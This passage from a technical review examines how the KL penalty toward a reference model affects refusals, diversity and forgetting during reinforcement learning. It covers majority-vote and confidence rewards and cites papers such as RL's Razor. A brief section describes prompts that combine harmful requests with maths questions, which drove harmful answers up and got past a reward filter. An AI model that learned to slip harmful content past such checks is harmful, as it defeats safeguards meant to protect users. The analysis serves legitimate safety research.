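change in safety = rise in success rate × (safety rate among successes − safety rate among failures)

Suppose 95% of the reference model's successful responses are safe, compared with 99% of its failures, and training raises the success rate from 50% to 90%. Safety then falls by 0.4 × 4, or 1.6 percentage points. In the reckless example, the safety rates of successes and failures differ by 100 points, so safety falls by one point for each point the success rate rises.

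Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case limit on the change in safety: the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1, taken over the reference model's responses. This limit is loose. For the reckless answer at β = 1, it allows a change of 44 points when the true change is 13. At β = 0.5, the limit is 117 points, which rules out nothing, and the true change is 35. The limit is loose mostly because it ignores how much the safety score varies under the reference model. Multiplying it by the standard deviation of that score, 0.3 here, gives the exact change in both cases.

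Cho and colleagues further assume that safety and success are independent among the responses to a prompt, which makes the covariance zero, so the optimum preserves the safety score exactly. They argue that a well-designed reward achieves this independence, for example by being zero outside the target task.

The assumption that reward is independent of safety is more plausible for some tasks than others. It is nearly true for a geometry problem, because almost every response is harmless and safety hardly varies. It is less clear for coding, because a program may pass its tests more easily if it skips a security check. For an assistant rewarded for completing requests, the assumption fails on harmful ones, where refusing scores 0 and complying scores 1. A developer could test the assumption before training by sampling responses from the reference model and comparing the safety rates of those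 that earn the reward and those that don't.

### Harmful answers before and after training

The experiments in the same paper used Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Six models had gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, with a program checking the answers, and two more had gone through supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Cho and colleagues compared each model with the one it started from on five sets of prompts: 1,000 varied harmful requests from the BeaverTails collection, 178 requests for hate speech, 100 unsafe instructions about physical safety, 100 harmful questions, and 40 prompts on polarising subjects such as immigration. One classifier marked each answer as harmful or not, and another scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4.

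On average, reinforcement learning lowered the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points and left the harmfulness score about where it was (a change of −0.02). Supervised fine-tuning raised the share by about 25 points and the score by 0.83. The averages hide a split among the models, which shows up on BeaverTails, by far the largest of the five sets:

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
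|---|---|---|---|
| Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths (REINFORCE++ algorithm) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths (GRPO algorithm) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| 7B | Reinforcement learning, maths | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| 7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| 7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| 32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 9.9% | 15.7% |
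| 32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| 32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.9% | 50.3% |

Four of the six models trained by reinforcement learning gave more harmful answers on this set than before training. The average fell because of the two that started from Math-7B, which already answered most harmful requests and so had few refusals to lose. The Instruct models are a better test of preservation, and all three versions trained from them got worse. The two 7B models' increases are small enough to be noise, but the 32B model's rise of 5.8 points is well outside the sampling error. On the other four sets, the 32B model changed by at most 2.5 points.

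The gap between the two training methods is large, but the model also learned less with reinforcement learning. The 32B model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 13.3% to 16.7% with reinforcement learning, and to 60.0% and 53.3% with the two supervised datasets. Part of the gap may exist because a model that learns less has less opportunity to lose its refusals.

It is also hard to credit the anchor with the outcome. In their own training runs, Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. Ten nats of divergence therefore reduced the reward by 0.001 or 0.01, while a correct answer added 1. They varied the algorithm, model size and task, but reported no run without the anchor.

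### Weak penalties and lost diversity

Values of β around 0.001 are common in this kind of training, and at that level the exponential in the formula greatly magnifies small differences in reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that with common settings even a perfectly optimised policy loses most of its diversity. Korbak and colleagues had earlier credited the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity.

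If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the best policy makes the one with the higher reward more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Responses with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference model, so a correct answer that was rare compared with another correct answer stays just as rare compared with it, however small β is.

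The same arithmetic applies to habits that developers want to keep. Suppose the reference model adds a safety warning to 99% of its answers on some topic, and the warning lowers the reward by 0.01 because the grader scores shorter text slightly higher. At β = 0.001, the odds of a warning fall by a factor of about 22,000, and the best policy includes the warning in fewer than 1% of answers. At β = 0.1, the odds fall by only about a tenth, and the warning stays in nearly 99% of answers. So a weak anchor protects a habit only when the reward is almost exactly the same with or without it, which is unlikely with a learned reward model.

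GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a small simulation with 100 possible outputs. One output had a reward of 0.75, and another had a reward of 1 but was less likely under the reference model. The formula predicts that the preference between these two outputs switches at β = 0.132. In the simulation, it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

Forward KL has a different optimum, but it also lost diversity in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments. *The Choice of Divergence*, a 2025 paper on the same problem, reports instead that forward KL kept several styles of solution where reverse KL left one. GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward rather than the penalty. Their method adds reward to answers that are above a quality threshold but that the reference model gives low probability, just enough to make all answers above the threshold equally probable at the optimum.

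### From the formula to a network

A real network can miss the optimum even on the prompts it trains on. In another experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave either answer the same reward if it was correctly formatted. According to the formula, the ratio of 1s to 2s should not have changed. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already picked more often.

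Dymetman offers two explanations and illustrates them with a model small enough to compute exactly. The model generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is rewarded when its last token matches its first. The reference model succeeds 35% of the time. The trained policy's choice of last token can depend only on the second token, so the policy cannot represent the ideal filtered distribution over all nine successful sequences. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token three times. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them. The ideal distribution gives about half its probability to the six successful sequences that contain two different tokens, which the trained policy almost never produced.

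Removing the handicap did not fully solve the problem, because with a small β the initial push toward higher success was so steep that the policy still collapsed before it got near the optimum. Starting from the solution for a moderate β made the collapse much milder. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem about large models, but it fits the runs that settled on a single number.

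A larger gap is that the penalty doesn't cover prompts outside the training set, as the objective in *Sparsity Curse* (2026) shows. Cho and colleagues split that objective into a separate problem for each training prompt. A prompt's share of the training set multiplies both its reward and its penalty, so the share cancels out of the solution. In theory, a harmful request that makes up one in a million training prompts therefore gets the same protection as one that makes up half of them.

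At a share of zero, that protection disappears, and a policy that always refuses the request scores the same as one that never does. The network's behaviour on such a prompt then depends on parameters that also affect its behaviour on the training prompts, as in the earlier example of a maths weight that also lowered the refusal rate. Shared parameters also undo the cancellation for rare prompts. When the network can't adjust its behaviour on each prompt separately, maximising the overall score will accept a small loss on one prompt in a million for a gain on the rest.

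Cho and colleagues trained their own models on mathematics problems and tested them on harmful requests. Training computed no reward or penalty on those requests, so the covariance formula doesn't apply to them. Refusals mostly held up, but this is an observation about how these particular networks generalise. The formula is equally consistent with a much larger drop than the 32B model's 5.8 points.

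## What does the anchor do in training without labels?

The formula for the best policy works with any reward, including one that comes from the model's own answers. Such a reward favours whatever the reference model already did most often, so training strengthens existing behaviours, good or bad, and the anchor determines by how much. Most experiments with self-generated rewards use no anchor, so they measure the drift that an anchor would have to limit.

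### A round of majority voting

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on test questions without using their answers. In the version by Zuo and colleagues, a response is rewarded if it matches the most common of 64 answers, whether or not that answer is right. The training algorithm then makes responses with rewards above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The next time the question comes up, the most common answer is determined again from the updated model's responses.

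Suppose 40 of the 64 responses give the answer 12. The average reward is then 0.625, so those 40 responses score 0.375 above it and the other 24 score 0.625 below it. If all 64 responses agree, they all score exactly the average, and the reward no longer affects training on that question. Only the KL penalty, if there is one, still does.

### How a vote amplifies a habit

When the question is a harmful request, we can count all refusals as one answer and all compliant responses as another. If the reference model refuses more than half the time, refusals win the vote and earn the reward. The best policy multiplies the odds of the winning answer by exp(1/β), a result He and colleagues give for majority votes in general.

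| Reference model refuses | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 92% | 99.997% |
| 51% | 63% | 88% | 99.996% |
| 49% | 37% | 12% | 0.004% |
| 40% | 29% | 8% | 0.003% |

*Refusal rate under the best policy when the majority response earns a reward of 1*

The anchor limits how far training moves the model but doesn't correct the direction. Going from 60% to 92% and going from 40% to 8% both produce a divergence of 0.26 nats, so the anchor penalizes the improvement and the damage equally. Near 50%, small differences in the reference model have a large effect on the outcome. At β = 0.5, a difference of two percentage points in the reference model becomes a difference of 77 points after training.

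An anchor can reverse the vote in one case, when training on other questions has flipped the model's majority answer. Suppose the reference model refuses 90% of the time, but the current model has dropped to 45%, so the vote now rewards compliance. With a frozen reference model and β = 0.5, the best policy under that reward refuses 55% of the time, which is a majority, so the vote goes back to rewarding refusals. At β = 0.1, the best policy refuses only 0.04% of the time, and the vote keeps rewarding compliance. To reverse the vote, β must be above 1/ln(odds), where the odds are those of the reference model's usual behaviour. This threshold is 0.46 for a behaviour with a 90% share and 2.5 for one with a 60% share, so a clearer habit can be restored with a weaker anchor. The prompt must also be in the training set.

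All of this assumes that the reference model stays frozen. He et al. analyse the case where the current policy becomes the reference at every round. Each round can then multiply the odds by exp(1/β) again. With β = 2, a refusal rate of 60% could reach 71% after one round, 95% after five and more than 99% after ten. These figures are an upper limit on the speed, because a real update covers only part of the distance to each round's optimum. He et al. prove that the majority's share converges to 1 if the winning answer never changes and every update increases its share, so a moving reference slows the drift but does not limit how far it goes.

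*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar proposition that the probability of the most likely answer converges to 1 even if that answer is wrong. Its explanation treats the objective as raising that answer's log-probability with no penalty. Under the plain formula with a frozen reference model and β = 0.5, the probability would stop at 92% in the example above.

The training algorithm can move that stopping point. The usual choice is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which divides each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The standard deviation shrinks as the responses come to agree, so the reward pulls relatively harder, while the KL penalty normally stays outside the division. Let p be the current refusal rate, z its log-odds and z₀ the log-odds under the reference model. With plain rewards, training settles where β(z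 − z₀) = 1. With GRPO and many samples per question, it settles where

β(z − z₀) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

For a model that starts at 60% with β = 2, this gives about 87% instead of 71%. If β is below about 1.8, the equation has no solution, and the refusal rate keeps rising until nearly every group of samples is unanimous.

### Rewards for confidence and coherence

Confidence rewards work without a vote or an answer that a program can extract. He et al. compare several of them. Self-certainty measures how far each next-token distribution is from giving all tokens equal probability. The token-level entropy reward is higher when these distributions concentrate on a few tokens. Two others use the probability of the response, either multiplied over all its tokens or as an average log-probability per token.

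The average log-probability is instructive because it cancels part of the anchor. Written out, the KL penalty adds two terms to the objective:

−β Σ π(y) ln π(y) + β Σ π(y) ln π₀(y)

The left-hand term favours variety, and the right-hand term favours responses that were likely under the reference model. If all responses are L tokens long, the confidence reward adds (1/L) Σ π(y) ln π(y), which is the variety term with the opposite sign and a weight of 1/L. When β is larger than 1/L, the best policy is proportional to

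π₀(y)^(β/(β − 1/L))

When β is 1/L or less, the best policy puts all its probability on the reference model's single most likely response.

For responses of 1,000 tokens, 1/L is 0.001. With β = 0.002, the exponent is 2, so odds of 3 to 2 between two responses become 9 to 4. When β falls to 0.001, which is about the value commonly used, the anchor stops preserving any variety and only the top response survives.

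He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with five of these rewards, tuning the settings for each. The product of token probabilities led to very short answers, because every extra token makes the product smaller. Average log-probability and token-level entropy both led to repetition. Majority voting and self-certainty deteriorated more slowly. An anchor may offer little help against repetition, because a language model that has just seen a phrase several times tends to assign a high probability to another copy. Jaques and colleagues' molecule generator had a similar problem with carbon chains.

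Coherence rewards compare answers across questions. In Co-Reward, as He and colleagues describe it, a response earns one point for matching the majority answer to its own question and another for matching the majority answer to a rephrased version. Suppose the reference model refuses one wording of a harmful request 90% of the time and another wording 40% of the time. The majority answers conflict, so refusing and complying each earn one point on both wordings. Because the rewards are equal, the best policy keeps the reference model's refusal rates of 90% and 40%. If the majority answers agreed, the majority behaviour would earn two points, which has the same effect as halving β with a one-point reward.

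Pooling the votes goes further, because it can strengthen a refusal that a separate vote would weaken. With three wordings that the reference model refuses 90%, 80% and 40% of the time, the pooled refusal rate is 70%, so refusals earn the reward on all three. At β = 0.5, the refusal rate on the weakest wording rises from 40% to 83%, whereas a vote on that wording alone would have lowered it to 8%. This advantage of coherence over separate votes comes from the reward, not the anchor. A pooled vote can also remove a refusal that was right for one wording but unusual for the others.

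### Harmful answers after majority-vote training

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested whether majority voting changes a model's safety. They trained five small instruction-tuned models on questions from the AMC, a mathematics competition. The KL coefficient was zero, so there was no anchor. In some runs they added prompts equal in number to 60% of the maths questions, either harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals or 50 ordinary instructions from a public dataset. They then used a classifier to count how many responses to harmful requests were harmful.

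| Model | Before | Maths alone | Maths and harmful prompts | Maths and ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% | 24% | 5% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% | 21% | 10% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% | 7% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% | 4% | 1% | 20% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |

*Harmful answers to one collection of harmful requests. The 3B model's starting rate was 4% in the runs with ordinary prompts.*

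Training on maths alone made little difference. The same was true on two other collections of harmful requests, except that the Llama 3B model's rate on one of them fell from 35% to 5%. So the narrowest kind of label-free training mostly left safety unchanged even without an anchor, which leaves little for an anchor to improve in this setting.

When the training set included harmful requests, four of the five models gave fewer harmful answers. This fits the idea that training amplifies a model's more common behavior, since all five started with harmful rates well below half on this collection and safe responses would usually have won the vote.

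The results on a collection designed to defeat Llama 3 8B fit less well. Three models started with harmful rates above half. The rate rose from 82% to 94% in the Qwen 1.5B model, but it fell slightly in the Llama 8B model, from 90% to 88%, and from 74% to zero in the Qwen 0.5B model. Khattar and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the program's use of the last token of a response as the answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful responses end in many different ways, so their votes are split. If 26% of responses are refusals with the same ending and the other 74% all end differently, the refusals get the reward, and at β = 0.5 the best policy would raise their share to 72%.

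The vote therefore amplifies the most common extracted answer, which may not be the most common behaviour. A developer who knows only the refusal rate can't predict the direction of the drift.

Ordinary instructions had the opposite effect to harmful ones. Harmful answers increased in all five models, most of all in the Llama 3B model, where they rose from 4% to 20%. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the vote rewarded following instructions in general, and that this carried over to harmful requests. They didn't test that explanation directly. The result matters for anchoring because these runs contained no harmful requests. A KL penalty on the training prompts would have covered only maths questions and ordinary instructions, so it would not have measured the change in the Llama 3B model's responses to harmful requests. It could have limited that change only indirectly, by restraining the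 shared weights.

The added prompts also cost the models much of what they had gained in mathematics:

| Model | Before | Maths alone | Maths and harmful prompts | Maths and ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1% | 16.9% |
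| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 9.5% |

*Accuracy on AMC questions. In the comparison with ordinary prompts, the paper puts the 8B model's maths-alone figure at 11.0%.*

Khattar and colleagues ran the mixed training for 350 steps instead of 250 so the models would see as many maths questions as before. The loss is therefore not just due to less practice. In the training logs, they found models reusing stock phrases on unrelated problems. For example, the smallest Llama model often wrote that a problem was a classic and that the answer was 0.

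Those stock phrases also cast some doubt on the safety gains. The classifier counted harmful responses, so a model that answered everything with stock phrases would be rated harmless even if it never refused a request. Some of the drop in harmful answers may therefore be a loss of competence. An anchor strong enough to keep the models' language varied might have preserved accuracy but reduced the apparent gain in safety.

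Khattar and colleagues also built prompts that combined a harmful request with a maths question. The vote on the maths answer rewarded responses that dealt with both. In one set of runs, the Llama 8B model's harmful rate rose from about 1% to 45%, and its AMC accuracy fell to 3.3%. With a different source of harmful requests, the harmful rate rose for 100 steps and then returned to normal. The researchers also tested a filter that withheld the reward whenever the winning answer was not a number. It worked against plain harmful prompts but failed against the combined ones, because their answers were numbers.

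### When a wrong answer wins

It is easier to see how training entrenches a majority answer with maths questions than with refusals, because researchers can check which answers are correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes errors from unlucky sampling, which shrink exponentially as the number of votes grows, from cases where the model's most likely answer is wrong. The paper concludes that nobody can identify those cases in general without outside information, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one.

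In one of its runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the 2025 AIME, on which it initially scored 0.8%. The winning answers were almost never right, but agreement among the responses still climbed towards 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

The paper's proposed method includes an anchor with a coefficient of 0.1, but its reference model is the policy from the previous step. The method and all three of its competitors collapsed on that AIME test. On a set of harder maths questions from MMLU-Pro, however, the method raised the same model's accuracy from 39.5% to 45.3%, while standard majority voting lowered it to 10.9%. The paper doesn't isolate the moving anchor's share of that gain, because the method also weights training examples differently and stores old answers, but it does test the stored answers separately. When a question had once produced unanimous responses and a later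 vote contradicted them, training went back to imitating the stored responses, which act as a fixed point, unlike the previous step's policy. This raised the accuracy of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on another maths test from 56.3% to 58.4%.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual maths problems through training with no anchor (a KL coefficient of zero). The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems and remained able to. They learned to solve another 0.7%, but got substantially worse at 21.6% that they had mostly answered correctly at the start. On problems that ended badly, the correct answer often won the vote early on. For the Llama 3B model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, it won about 58% of the time at first and almost never in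 the last third of training. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes this kind of lock-in as a race between the leading answers.

The size of the damage is uncertain because Lin and colleagues' figures are hard to reconcile. They class 53.8% of the Llama model's MATH-500 problems as degraded, with an average loss of 63 percentage points. That alone should have lowered overall accuracy by about 34 points, and no other group of problems gained nearly enough to make up for it. Yet the model's test score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The ranking of the models is more believable. Only 0.8% of MATH-500 problems degraded for the strongest model, Qwen3-4B, because most of its initial majority answers were right.

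Lin and colleagues' remedy changes the reward instead of adding an anchor. It reduces the reward while the winning answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to common minority answers, and skips many updates on questions where a contested answer has become dominant. This raised the Llama model's average over four tests from 24.1% to 29.2%. A frozen anchor would also keep minority answers possible, since the best policy never reduces their odds by more than a factor of exp(1/β). That factor is 7.4 at β = 0.5 but has more than 400 digits at β = 0.001.

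### Collapse across many questions

Training on many questions can end with the model giving the same answer to all of them, whereas a vote on one question can at worst lock in one wrong answer. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on between 32 and 16,384 maths problems, for 600 steps each time. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more, agreement among the model's answers kept rising while the share of correct rewards fell.

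Small training sets did surprisingly little harm. In one run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was initially almost always wrong. The model became more certain of those wrong answers but still improved on two other maths tests. They argue that training on a few problems changes the model's behaviour only locally.

They support this by measuring the divergence from the starting model, which after 600 steps was 0.057 nats with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The stable run and the collapsing run therefore differed by only about 0.06 nats. At β = 0.1, that difference changes the reward by 0.006, while agreeing with the majority adds 1. A KL budget could in principle have separated the two runs, but only if it were far tighter than the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed.

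The same study comes closest to an ablation of the anchor. Its default settings have no KL penalty, but He and colleagues varied KL regularisation, sampling temperature, batch size and the number of responses per question across five self-generated rewards. Training eventually deteriorated under nearly all combinations. When they combined the settings that had helped stability and kept training, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. They conclude that tuning affects when collapse happens but does not prevent it. For the anchor, that conclusion can hold only within the range of strengths they tried, since a large enough KL coefficient β keeps any policy at its starting point. The ablation measured only accuracy and agreement, so it does not show how the anchor affects refusals.

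*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation for the effect of training-set size. In the simplest version, every question has two possible answers, and the log-odds between them are the sum of a part specific to that question and a part shared by all questions. The shared part could be a general preference for short answers or for a particular number. With N questions, each specific part gets 1/N of the training signal, while the shared part gets signal from every question. Voting amplifies any small shared bias while the model still has no strong preference between the answers to many questions. Once the model has settled on an answer to each question separately, the bias fades. With more questions, the model takes longer to settle, so the bias has more time to grow.

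Ding's objective has no KL term. With three votes per question, the average update to a question's log-odds is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of one of the two answers. A shared bias grows while p is between 21% and 79%. The critical number of questions is approximately

N = 2.6 / (λ² × ln(F*/F))

where λ is the strength of the shared part, F is the update at the starting probability, F* is its value at the edge of the undecided range (0.096), and the constant 2.6 comes from simulations. If λ = 0.1 and the model starts with a 62% preference on each question, the formula gives a little over 500. In simulations, the switch from stable training to collapse came at about 536. Above it, agreement approached 100% while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every question got the same answer.

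This also qualifies the claim in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) that majority voting and shared parameters together inevitably lead to one answer for every input. In Ding's model they do so only above the critical size, and not at all if the model being trained starts out confident on every question. To prevent this collapse, *Don't Peek at the Answer* stops gradients from flowing through the answer itself, so that training changes only the reasoning before it. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch of votes have a shared component. If they don't, they can largely cancel, which would help explain why training on wrong majorities sometimes works.

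A penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model adds the term −β p(1 − p)(z − z₀) to each question's update in Ding's equations, where β is the penalty coefficient, z is the current log-odds and z₀ is the reference model's. In the resulting equations, a shared bias stops growing at every level of confidence once β exceeds 0.5. With 65 votes per question, the threshold is about 3, because a larger vote is more sensitive to a small majority. An anchor could therefore prevent this kind of collapse, but a coefficient of 0.001 is hundreds or thousands of times too small.

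Ding tested a different stabiliser, a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across each batch. In a small Transformer trained to compare sums of digits, the bonus prevented collapse to a single answer, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network learned another pattern that kept the answers balanced but was unrelated to the task. A KL penalty acts on each question separately, so in the linear version of the theory it would resist those other patterns as well.

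It isn't known how far this carries over to language models. Ding didn't test a pretrained one, and the theory underestimated the risk of collapse even in the small Transformer, where a network whose initial measurements implied no risk collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. In some other networks, the predictions failed partly because the theory treats the links between questions as fixed, when they actually changed during training. The evidence that the shared direction causes collapse is stronger. The network never collapsed when Ding redesigned it to remove that direction, but it did when Ding put the direction back.

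### Continued training on unlabelled text

Continued pretraining takes its targets from the documents, so it doesn't train the model on a vote among its own answers. It can still weaken refusals if the documents contain a different response to similar requests, or if learning from them changes weights that refusals depend on.

For this kind of training, forward KL gives an exact answer. Let q be the frequency of each continuation in the documents after a given piece of text. Minimising the usual next-token loss plus β times the forward KL gives

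π* = (q + β π₀)/(1 + β)

This is the weighted average from shrinkage theory. Suppose a forum archive contains dangerous questions, 5% of the replies to them are refusals, and the reference model would refuse 90% of the time. With β = 1, the trained model refuses 47.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, it refuses about 13% of the time. A stronger anchor preserves more of the refusal habit, but a developer who wants to keep nearly all of it has to give up nearly all of what the model would learn from the documents at that point in the text.

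Most documents contain no such exchange, and for those the formula has no bearing on refusals. A chat model usually refuses after special markers that open the user's and the assistant's turns, which plain documents lack. A penalty computed on these documents compares the two models' predictions of text such as encyclopaedia articles or court rulings. It can limit changes to weights that refusals also depend on, but it doesn't measure whether the model still refuses.

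The experiments on label-free training don't establish how large this loss is. The runs by He and colleagues use maths and number puzzles, not documents. The nearest safety measurement comes from Khattar and colleagues, whose runs with ordinary instructions show that harmless training material can raise the rate of harmful answers by 2 to 16 percentage points in models with no anchor. But those models learned from votes on their own responses, not from documents, so the figures can't be applied to continued pretraining. They also don't show how much of the rise an anchor penalty would have prevented.

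## Does a small divergence on the training task mean that other behaviour is intact?

A developer can easily measure divergence on the training prompts, but not on everything else that users might ask. If divergence on the training prompts also predicted changes elsewhere, an anchor would protect more than its formula implies, because restraining drift on maths questions would also limit damage to unrelated behaviour.

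Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, provide the main evidence for a link between divergence on the training task and changes in other behaviour. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. On each task they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Both methods needed labels or a checker, and no run used a reference-model anchor.

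The researchers then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense (HellaSwag and Winogrande), general knowledge (MMLU), popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), instruction following (IFEval) and programming (HumanEval). Reinforcement learning left these scores almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task only by lowering them, most sharply in the maths runs. The trade-off persisted when the researchers repeated the supervised chemistry runs with larger models of 7 and 14 billion parameters.

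To find out what determines forgetting, they built a toy version with a three-layer image classifier. They first trained it to recognise clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, counting any digit of the right parity as a correct answer. They then trained it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Across roughly 500 checkpoints for each of five training methods, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against forward KL on the digits. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Reverse KL, the direction used in the standard penalty, predicted forgetting nearly as well (R² = 0.93). Measures of how far the weights had moved had an R² of at most 0.58.

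In the language models, the R² for forward KL was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy. They acknowledge that they can't explain why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old skills.

### Why training on a model's own outputs stays close

Many policies can solve the same task. Suppose the toy classifier sees an even digit and gives each of the five even labels a probability of 16% and each odd label 4%. The closest policy that is always right raises every even label to 20%, with a reverse KL of 0.22 nats from the original. A supervised dataset that labels every even digit "0" pushes the classifier toward putting 100% on that label, which is also always right but has a reverse KL of 1.83 nats.

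Reinforcement learning tends toward the closer policy because it samples from the current model and reinforces the samples that succeed. Discarding the failures and keeping the successes in their original proportions gives the successful distribution with the smallest reverse KL from the one sampled. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this step leads to the closest successful policy the model can represent. Their proof assumes the policies have a mathematical form that neural networks generally lack, and real training can miss that solution. In GX-Chen and colleagues' runs, a model asked to pick 1 or 2 at random settled on one number.

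If staying close to the original model limits forgetting, a model should also forget little under supervised training when the labels keep it close. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by computing, for each digit image, the always-correct distribution closest to the original model's and drawing labels from it. Training on these "oracle" labels preserved more of the model's performance on the clothing task than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning also matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting.

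Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training by making wrong answers less likely. On the chemistry task, a version that learned only from its correct samples forgot roughly as little as the full method. SimPO, which learns from wrong answers but uses a fixed dataset, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The protection therefore came from sampling the current model's outputs.

These results support staying close to the reference model, but they are weak evidence about using a penalty to stay there. Only one of the five toy methods had anchored runs, with a coefficient of 0.1. Majority-vote training also samples from the current model, so it should stay somewhat close to the reference without a penalty. Staying close doesn't make it safe, since only about 0.06 nats separated the stable and collapsing runs of He and colleagues.

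### A weaker correlation

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. On general knowledge, supervised training raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's score by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning with checked answers raised the general knowledge score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tasks.

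However, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was only 0.52. The table covers the two smaller models. Each cell gives the KL on the training task, then the average loss on other tasks in percentage points.

| Model and training task | Supervised, own answers | Supervised, larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
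| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

In every row, reinforcement learning has the smallest KL and the smallest drop in score. But when the two kinds of supervised training are compared, the larger KL goes with more forgetting in only two of the six rows. The amount of forgetting at a given KL also varies by task. One Qwen run lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0, while a Llama run lost nothing at 70.6. A KL budget that was safe for Countdown could therefore be far too loose for general knowledge.

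The two studies' headline figures aren't on the same scale. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve and reported R², while Chen and colleagues reported a linear correlation of 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of only 0.27. But the studies disagree less than these figures suggest, because Chen and colleagues pooled three tasks with very different typical divergences. When the correlation is calculated for each task from the table, it is 0.75 for instructions and 0.90 for each of the other two. Each of these correlations is based on six runs and mostly reflects the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training.

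The data differ too. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of one language model with varied settings, but the table has one result for each combination of model, task and method, and each KL is estimated from 100 examples. Chen and colleagues' average of forgotten tasks also includes two safety datasets and a maths test.

The "own answers" column suggests that the choice of labels doesn't by itself determine how much a model drifts and forgets. Those models trained on correct answers sampled from the starting model. Much like the oracle labels, these answers are in effect samples from the closest successful policy, yet the models still drifted far and forgot a lot. A likely reason is that each question had at most five sampled answers, so the network learned those particular texts instead of the distribution behind them. Drawing fresh answers at the start of each pass through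 the data removed most of the forgetting. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of self-generated labels, as Wen and colleagues do, therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will stay close to its starting point.

Chen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with the anchor penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). The balance of learning and forgetting was similar in both cases, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. So in most of their runs, the penalty was not the reason the model forgot so little.

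### A stronger penalty or some old data

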